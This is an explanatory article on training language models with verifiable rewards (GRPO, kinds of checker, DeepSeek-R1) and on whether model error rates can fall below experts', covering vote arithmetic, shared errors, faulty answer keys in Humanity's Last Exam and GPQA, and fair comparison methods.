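# Training language models on verifiable rewards, and whether their error rates can fall below those of experts

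## What is training on verifiable rewards, and what counts as an error?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. Suitable tasks include arithmetic, competition mathematics, formal proofs, computer programs and short factual questions. The reward is called "verifiable" because it comes from a program or from comparison with a reference answer, whereas earlier methods relied on people's preferences. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

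A model that only imitates human writing learns the mistakes in that writing along with the knowledge. Training on verifiable rewards gives the model credit only for answers that a checker marks correct, so the model's error rate might in principle fall below that of the experts whose work it first learned from. Whether it does depends on the kind of task and on what counts as an error.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

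Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for the training run that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an example from a model of about one billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With no worked examples in the prompt, 62.6% of the model's responses had the requested format, but only 0.08% were correct. One response repeated the question inside the answer tags.

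Fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller, chosen set of texts, usually questions paired with good answers. The model quickly learns format and style from these texts. However, someone has to supply the answers, and the model learns to reproduce them even when they don't show the best way to reach a solution. The DeepSeek team argued that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking that a model would benefit from learning.

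In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a numerical score for it, and shifts towards the answers that scored well, without being shown how to reach them. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences. Its predictions serve as the scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same process but replaces the reward model with a check of the answer.

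### One training step

Most RLVR now uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO (Shi, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, 2026). Each step starts with questions whose answers the trainers already know. The model writes a group of answers to each question, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the answers differ. In DeepSeek's run, each step covered 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers in all.

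*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how answers are usually checked in mathematics. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a box. A program then extracts the boxed answer and compares it with the known answer. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning.

The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group. If the G answers earned rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of answer i is

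A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose that two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, by a formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), is √(k(G − k))/G for k right answers out of G, here √12/8, or about 0.433. Each right answer therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The two right answers together weigh exactly as much as the six wrong ones. Had only one of the eight been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more.

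Finally, the algorithm updates the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, as Shi and colleagues point out, so a faulty step inside a right answer becomes more probable along with the sound ones. To keep the change small, clipping removes any gain from pushing the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one past a set limit, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy. The next step samples from the updated model, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

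The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is right, because every reward is 1 and so equals the mean. (The spread is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The same holds when every answer is wrong. More generally, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that the size of the update from a question is proportional to the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which is largest when half the answers are right.

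Groups with identical rewards carry no signal, and they are common in practice. For the one-billion-parameter model above, with a 0.08% success rate, all eight answers in a group are wrong with probability 0.994. A run of 200 steps would use 6,400 groups to get about 40 that carried any signal. A better prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups are informative. The problem persists as the model improves, because questions that were once too hard become too easy. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on MATH, a set of competition problems, in which 58.77% of steps produced groups with identical rewards, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. In a more extreme test, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) selected 190 problems on which a small model got either all 512 attempts right or all 512 wrong. On those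 problems the reward signal vanished and the drift penalty dominated the update.

### Kinds of checker

The simplest checker extracts the model's final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer in an answer key. Exact character matching would treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, so more careful checkers allow numerical tolerances or use computer algebra. For multiple-choice questions, the checker only needs to match the option. DeepSeek's data for R1 included about 26,000 mathematics problems and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions that can be checked in these ways.

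For code, the checker runs the program. A solution to a contest problem receives a reward if it produces the right output on hidden test cases, and a bug fix receives one if it passes the project's own tests. Developers sometimes have to create the tests. For about 7,600 problems from two contest sites that do not publish their tests, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generate candidate tests, used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

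A mathematical proof has no final number to compare, and DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness is hard to determine. Proof assistants such as Lean can check proofs automatically. A person or machine writes the proof in a formal language, and a small trusted program confirms that each step follows from the rules. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Goedel-Prover among the systems that learn from these checks. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is proven, but Gupta and Joshi caution that this statement may not match the intended problem.

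When none of these checkers is suitable, another language model can check whether the response agrees with the reference answer. This extends the method to free-text answers, but the model is less predictable than a fixed rule. All four kinds of checker sometimes accept wrong answers (false positives) or reject right ones (false negatives).

### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) introduced GRPO. The standard algorithm at the time, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward from a partly written answer. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) estimates that this roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training. With 64 answers to each question,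 GRPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. A learned reward model still scored the answers, so this was not quite RLVR, although the reward model's training labels came from a rule that judged final answers.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model's score with 10 points for a verifiably correct response and 0 otherwise, and trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems and half were instructions with a constraint that a small program could test. *Tulu 3* presented the method as a simplification of earlier work that trained models on their own correct solutions or on the results of running code. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the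 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, probably because it had little room to improve.

DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, showed a much larger effect. Its experimental variant, R1-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model without fine-tuning it first, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so its error rate fell from 84.4% to 22.1%. Taking the most common answer among many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%. The responses also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had given the model examples of such reasoning to copy.

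The paper's human baseline for AIME is the average competitor in a contest for high-school students, who falls short of an expert. The contest also took place in early 2024, before the base model's text collection ended in July of that year, so some of its problems may have been in the pretraining data. DeepSeek filtered out matching passages but acknowledged that such a filter misses paraphrases. Still, memorization is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because the problems used in reinforcement learning all came from contests before 2023, and R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff.

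### Measures of error

If a test requires an answer to every question, any response that isn't correct is an error. On other tasks, a model can also abstain, for example by writing "I don't know". The error rate is then the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly, and it no longer equals 100% minus accuracy.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking a model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew, and getting three different wrong dates. They treat hallucinations as a special case of errors. Hallucination rates can be confusing because benchmarks use different denominators. One rate in *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides hallucinated responses by all responses except abstentions. In *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual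 questions, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) divide wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not get fully right, including abstentions, to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

The table below shows three invented models on an invented test of 1,000 questions, with no partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Error rate | Wrong, as share of answers given | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly |
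|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 350 | 50 | 60% | 35% | 36.8% | 87.5% |
| B | 450 | 150 | 400 | 45% | 15% | 25.0% | 27.3% |
| C | 800 | 150 | 50 | 80% | 15% | 15.8% | 75.0% |

Model A gives 150 more right answers than model B, so it ranks higher on accuracy, but it also makes more than twice as many false claims. Jackson and colleagues compute a second score, an index equal to right answers minus wrong answers as a percentage of all questions, and B leads on it by 30 to 25. Among real models, too, they found that neither of the two most accurate had the best index.

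B and C make the same number of false claims, so their error rates are equal. A smaller share of C's answers are false, yet C looks far worse than B by the rate in the last column. Readers therefore need to know the denominator of a hallucination rate to interpret it.

Kalai and colleagues point out that grading answers only as right or wrong favours guessing, since an abstention scores no better than a mistake. The plain RLVR reward also scores answers only as right or wrong. If a group of eight answers contains one lucky guess, one "I don't know" and six wrong answers, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65, while the abstention and the wrong answers each get −0.38.

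Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to its answers, about 80% of them are correct. A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. For example, it could be right on 60% of questions and report 60% confidence on every one. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates calibration from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. It measures this ability by the share of questions the model answers (coverage) and the error rate among those answers. Model B has 60% coverage and a 25% error rate.

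The last measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1, which DeepSeek estimated for AIME by averaging over 64 attempts at each problem. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right a quarter of the time has a pass@8 of about 90%. A model can therefore have a high pass@k and still be wrong most of the time, and a high pass@k helps a user only if something can pick out the right answer. In training, the checker does that. Pass@8 is also the chance that a group of eight answers contains a correct one, so where it is close to zero, training has almost no correct answers to reinforce.

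## Why could a model make fewer errors than the people it learned from?

The main reason for doubt is that a model trained to imitate human text should repeat the mistakes in it. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested this with questions in 38 categories that invite common misconceptions. It found that OpenAI's GPT-3 often repeated them, and predicted that larger models would do so more because they imitate human text more closely, including its falsehoods. Current models do much better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), majority votes among groups of models were right on about 85% of the TruthfulQA questions and wrong on about 8%, with no answer on the rest. However, these models have had a good deal of training besides imitation, and the questions have been public for years, so the result does not show that imitation alone overcomes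 the problem.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved an exact version of the objection. Suppose that k experts answer the same kinds of question, that the training data mixes their answers equally, and that the model has unlimited data. The model's probability for answer y to question x then becomes the average of the experts' probabilities:

f(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

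If the model draws its answers at random from these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. A model that imitates the experts perfectly can therefore beat the best of them only if it chooses its answers some other way.

### Averaging out independent mistakes

One alternative is to take the most common answer. If five people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

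0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 = 0.9421

The error rate falls from 20% to 5.8%. With eleven such people it falls to about 1.2%.

A model can take this kind of vote in a single answer, because its probabilities already reflect how many writers would say what. A setting called temperature controls how it uses them. At temperature 1, the model gives each answer as often as its probabilities indicate, and near temperature 0 it almost always gives the most probable one. Suppose that one chess player finds the best move in a certain position 40% of the time and otherwise plays a particular bad move, while another also finds the best move 40% of the time but otherwise plays a different bad move. Averaging the two gives 40% for the best move and 30% for each bad one. Near temperature 0, the model plays the best move every time, although neither player finds it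 even half the time. (The numbers are invented, but the example follows one by Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*.)

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on real chess games. They trained transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in game records from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained each model only on games between players rated below a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500, on a scale where the average player is rated about 1500. The records contained the moves and the result, but no board, rules or ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

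At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At higher temperatures this advantage disappeared. The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate moves in 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a vote removes occasional blunders. The researchers suggested that the third model failed because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who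 makes them. The training games partly support this, since moves varied less in the sets with higher cut-offs. But the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excluded most of the middle of the game.

The "experts" in this study are the people who supplied the data, and a 1000-rated player is weak. Imitation seems less effective near the top of the rating scale. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a newer chess model that reached a rating of 1837 and became almost no stronger after further training on the games of individual grandmasters, including Wesley So and Hikaru Nakamura. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

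Imitation can also combine what different people know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this using facts about fictional entities, which the model could not have learned in pretraining. In one experiment, each simulated expert had only 20% of the facts right and made random errors on the rest. A model trained on paragraphs written by 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The right answer rarely had a majority among the experts, but it was still the most common one because the wrong answers were scattered.

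In another experiment, each expert was right about only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Cunningham (2023) had argued similarly, in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, that a model answers questions about water like a hydrologist because hydrologists write much of the text about water. The model would do worse than the average person on subjects where the people who write most know least.

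A model that imitates experts can sometimes answer questions that none of them could answer alone. In the hardest test, each question required two facts known to different experts. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a method that used only simple word associations. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact, it got more than 60% right.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

Averaging depends on people making different mistakes. Suppose the five people above are still right 80% of the time, but on 10% of questions they share a mistake. On the other 90% they err independently, and each is right 88.9% of the time. Their majority is then right on 98.8% of those questions, or 89.0% of all questions, compared with 94.2% when all their errors were independent. Adding more people with the same misconception brings the figure closer to 90% but never above it.

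Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the general rule that if all the voters are wrong on the same share β of the questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. No vote among the models could therefore be right on more than 94.8%. A standard statistical model, fitted to how often pairs of models failed together, predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1%.

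A vote can also fall well short of this limit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Using better models does not necessarily prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, though some of that agreement may be because certain wrong options are closer to the truth.

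Repeated answers from one model overlap even more. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) estimates the effective number of independent votes as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as only 2.6 independent votes, and an unlimited number would count as 3.3.

These measurements are of votes among models, but the same arithmetic applies to the people who wrote a model's training text. If those people share a misconception, adding more of their text only makes the model more confident in it.

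### Replacing imitation with a checker

A checker can reward a right answer even when it is unpopular. Suppose a model gives a common wrong answer to some question 60% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers 10% of the time. A majority vote among the model's answers will pick the common wrong one. If RLVR samples ten answers in those proportions and the checker accepts only the three right ones, the GRPO formula gives each right answer an advantage of +1.53 and each wrong one −0.65. Training then makes the right answer more probable, however many people believe the wrong one.

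A chess experiment shows that a model trained to imitate people can make mistakes that its own internal information would let it avoid. Maia-2 predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating, including their blunders. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) selected positions where Maia-2 blundered at low rating settings but found the best move at high ones. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the model's internal activity with about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating setting. Retraining only the final layer to predict the best move instead of the human's move raised the model's accuracy on new positions from 14.4% to 82.8% at settings below 1200. Maia-2 already found these best moves at its highest setting, so the retraining recovered existing skill and did not take the model past its best sources.

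Training with a checker is practical because checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. One way to factor 8051 is to try dividing it by each prime in turn. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd, 83, works. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication. That multiplication is just as convincing if the solver guessed the factors or noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7², so even an unreliable model can produce an answer that deserves full confidence.

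Many mathematical problems are easier to check than to solve. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of proving that a large number is prime, which can take a lot of computation but can yield a certificate that a computer verifies quickly. For other tasks, people can do the hard part of checking in advance by writing test cases or an answer key. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

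An answer key makes answers easy to check, but people usually write the key, so training also rewards answers that match their mistakes. Checking a multiplication or a formal proof depends much less on anyone's opinion, although people still choose the problems.

### Measuring the gap between generating and checking

Researchers have also measured whether language models judge answers better than they produce them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models write 128 answers to each question and then judge each answer. They defined the generation-verification gap as

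gap = accuracy after filtering by the model's judgments − accuracy before filtering

If the judgments were perfect, filtering would leave only right answers for any question the model had answered correctly at least once. Filtering would not improve accuracy if the judgments were no better than chance.

On the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models had almost no gap. Medium and large models had a positive one when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The largest effect came from small Sudoku puzzles with a four-by-four grid. A Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and filtering by its own judgments raised this to 25.8%. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, although the rules of Sudoku are easy to check. A short program could have checked their grids without error, so the weakness lay in the models as judges and not in the task. (Whether a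 model can train on its own judgments is a separate question.)

For some tasks, checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it. Cook points out that finding a solution proves that one exists, whereas proving that none exists is usually harder, because a failed search may have stopped too soon. The obvious way to check a long sum is to add it up again, though taking a vote on each step can catch some mistakes.

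The gap is also small for isolated facts. A person who has forgotten someone's birthday cannot work it out, and can only judge a suggested date by the same faulty memory. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Song and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model was right 41.5% of the time. Filtering changed this by less than one percentage point, and smaller models showed the same pattern. An outside record can still settle such a question. But learning one person's birthday does not let a model infer another's, and Kalai and colleagues prove a limit on accuracy for facts of this kind.

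More recent work suggests that the gap for facts depends on how often the model has seen them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a fictional cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. With more training, they usually learned to do both, which closed the gap.

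Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 for real facts. The models did well at both tasks on recent stock-market closing prices, which many sources repeat, and poorly at both on old lottery numbers. Their performance on the scores of older basketball games fell in between. For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score only 50% of the time but accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two people disagreed about a score and one was right, the model would accept only the right claim about 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time.

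This result may be compatible with the earlier one. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves, whereas Song and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers, and a model is likely to judge its own mistakes plausible. Recognition was also unreliable when facts changed. After further training replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. More reasoning did not meaningfully improve the accuracy of the answers GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 produced.

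## How can an error rate below the experts' own be measured?

A model could make fewer errors than experts and still score worse than them on an ordinary test, because experts write the answer key. Where the key is wrong, a model loses a mark for giving the right answer.

Suppose that an exam has 1,000 questions and that its key is wrong on 40 of them (4%). A perfect model matches the key on the other 960 and scores 96%. Suppose also that an expert, who learned the subject from the same textbooks as the people who wrote the key, makes the same 40 mistakes and gets 20 other questions wrong. The expert matches the key on 980 questions and scores 98%. The table also includes a good but imperfect model, which answers all 40 of those questions correctly and gets 10 of the others wrong.

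| | Matches with the key | Error rate by the key | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 960 | 4% | 0% |
| Good model | 950 | 5% | 1% |
| Expert who shares the key's mistakes | 980 | 2% | 6% |

The good model makes one sixth as many errors as the expert, but appears to make two and a half times as many when both are scored against the answer key.

More generally, let ρ be the share of questions with a faulty key, e the expert's error rate on the other questions, and s the share of the faulty questions on which the expert gives the key's wrong answer. The expert outscores a perfect model whenever

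ρ × s > (1 − ρ) × e

With ρ at 4% and every mistake shared, this happens if e is below about 4.2%. If the expert shares only half of the mistakes, the threshold falls to about 2.1%. Such a key has little effect on a test where everyone gets a third of the questions wrong, but a large effect when the error rates being compared are only a few percent. A faulty key can also inflate a model's score if the model learned the same misconception from its training text.

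### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The share of faulty questions can be much higher than 4%. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. They tried each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which reviewers with graduate degrees then refined and narrowed down.

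A filter of this kind concentrates mistakes. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, that 50 of them have a wrong key, and that the models can solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter discards 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly contradicts the key and so appears to fail. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%, and the reviewers have to find them. (The numbers are invented, though HLE's filter also rejected about four fifths of attempts.)

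In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole exam. Outside specialists separately judged each question, its final answer and its written solution. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house reviewers weighed the models' answers along with the specialists' verdicts. Only 668 questions (27%) passed unchanged. When a question looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and a final group of experts chose between or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions (46%). The other 689 (28%) remained uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or the auditors lacked the necessary expertise.

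One faulty question asked how often a language model should accept tokens drafted by an identical model. The answer key gave a rate below 1, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently when drafting and when checking. The auditors changed the answer to exactly 1, because in theory the two models assign the same probabilities. The original answer was reasonable for real hardware, so whether a key is wrong can depend on how one reads the question.

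The 46% figure overstates the share of questions with a faulty answer key, because some of the questions it counts had a fault only in the written solution, which graders ignore. The changes in score allow a better estimate. In the table below, all figures are accuracies on questions without images, and the last two columns cover only questions whose wording or key the auditors changed.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
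|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the changed questions and 9.95 points on the whole set. If nothing else affected its score, the changed questions make up 9.95/38.04 of the set, or 26%. The same calculation gives 24% to 29% for the other six models that Zhai and colleagues list. So about a quarter of the questions had a defect that could affect a score. When the defect was in the answer, the answer was usually wrong rather than incomplete or badly formatted.

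About 15% of GPT-5.2's errors under the original key disappeared after the corrections. The order of the seven models on the whole set did not change, so the original exam was more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring their error rates.

All seven models did better on the changed questions, after correction, than on the exam as a whole. The filter would produce this result, since many of these questions were never especially hard and got into the exam only because the key was wrong. Another possible explanation is that the reviewers could see the models' answers, so some corrected keys may be biased towards the answers models tend to give. The auditors work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. Hiding from the reviewers which answers came from models would have helped to separate the two explanations.

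The exam now has a successor, HLE-Diamond. According to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of models, it has 1,000 cleaned and updated questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, which research communities helped to refine. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing its scores on the two versions. It ran the original exam on 2,158 text questions only, whereas HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images. A model's higher score on HLE-Diamond therefore does not show how many of its errors on the original exam were really errors in the answer key.

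### The expert baseline in GPQA

Humanity's Last Exam reports a marked gap between models and the "expert human frontier", but its results list only models. Its questions cover more than a hundred subjects, so no single person could serve as the baseline. GPQA, which Rein and colleagues introduced in 2024, by contrast has a measured human baseline. Its 448 four-option multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and are designed so that a web search would not give away the answer.

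*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human scores. Experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in hindsight. The 65% figure is the usual one, and it is more comparable to a model's score, which also counts every mismatch with the answer key. Highly skilled people from outside the field got only 34%, although they spent more than 30 minutes on average and had unrestricted web access. Random guessing gives 25%, so if people guessed at random whenever they did not know, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

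The experts' 35% error rate applies to questions that other specialists wrote to be difficult, so it is weak evidence of how often a chemist is wrong at work.

Comparisons with models usually use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if two independent experts had answered it correctly and most of the outsiders had not. The list of tests accompanying Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the 65% and 34% as accuracies on Diamond, but *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives them for the full set. They can hardly be right for both, because the Diamond questions were selected partly for having been answered correctly by the experts, whose accuracy on them must therefore be well above 65%. That higher accuracy partly reflects the selection, so a fair baseline needs new experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

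The selection does make Diamond's answer key more trustworthy, because a wrong answer remains in the key only if both experts independently picked the same wrong option as the author. The full set has a weaker key, but it has a usable expert score, which Diamond lacks.

GPT-4 got 39% on Diamond when the test came out. By January 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* cited GPQA as a test on which models had quickly reached near-perfect scores, and Artificial Analysis leaves it out of the nine tests in its current main index. Models now clearly answer questions of this kind better than the PhD-level experts did under the original conditions. It is hard to say how much better, because a model that scores 95% on 198 questions has missed only about ten, and the random choice of questions makes the score uncertain by about three percentage points either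 way. A few remaining errors in the answer key could also account for a good part of those ten misses.

### What makes a comparison fair

The experts compared with a model need to specialise in the topics being tested. On GPQA, people scored 65% in their own field and 34% outside it, and even a PhD covers only a small part of a field. A comparison between a model and "physicists" can therefore easily become a comparison with people working outside their speciality.

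The model and the experts also need the same tools and time. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond without tools, so its results aren't comparable to those of a specialist with a library and a search engine. Testing with or without tools is reasonable, as long as the same rule applies to both. The experts need to be paid according to how many questions they answer correctly, because a bored volunteer makes slips that a careful professional would catch. HLE's $500,000 prize fund instead rewarded people for writing questions.

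The questions should be new to the model. HLE's builders list models released after the exam separately, because the models' developers had access to the questions. They also keep some questions private to detect models that have learned the public ones. Artificial Analysis also divides AA-Omniscience v1.1, its test of factual knowledge, into public and private questions. At its launch in October 2026, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so the two sets are about equally hard. If models later scored higher on the public set, that would suggest its questions had leaked into their training data.

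The most useful safeguard against a faulty key is to have judges settle the disagreements without knowing who gave which answer. If a model and an expert give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the question cannot affect the difference between their error rates:

expert's error rate − model's error rate = (disagreements where the model is right − disagreements where the expert is right) / all questions

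In the invented exam of 1,000 questions above, suppose that the good model and the expert never err on the same question. They then disagree on 70 questions. Judges who ruled correctly would find the model right on 60 of these and the expert right on 10. Without consulting the key, they would recover the true difference of five percentage points between the error rates of 6% and 1%. To find the error rates themselves, they would also need to check a sample of the questions on which the two agreed, since some of those answers may be wrong. The method fails if the judges share the expert's misconceptions. They therefore need more time than the expert had, access to sources, and permission to declare a question undecidable, as the HLE auditors did for 689.

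Low error rates also take many questions to measure. If experts err on 2% of questions and a model on 1%, and each answers a separate sample, each sample needs about 2,300 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, a model's unreliability may not show up if it tries each question only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The best five got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related variants.

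### Checkers that need no expert's answer

Some checkers avoid most of these difficulties because they don't need the right answer in advance. If a model proves something that experts thought false, and the proof assistant Lean accepts the proof, the experts were wrong. Proof checking also works on problems whose answer nobody knows. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean formalization of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but that statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

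Running a program does the same for calculation. A computer can multiply two twenty-digit numbers with a negligible chance of error, and its answer can be used to grade an accountant and a model equally strictly. A measured error rate of one in a thousand can then be trusted, which it could not be on an exam where a quarter of the questions needed repair. Running code against tests is less conclusive, because someone has to write the tests, and the tests can miss faults. Even with a perfect checker, the experts still have to attempt the same tasks before their error rate can be compared with the model's.

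## How accurate are models at arithmetic and other long exact calculations?

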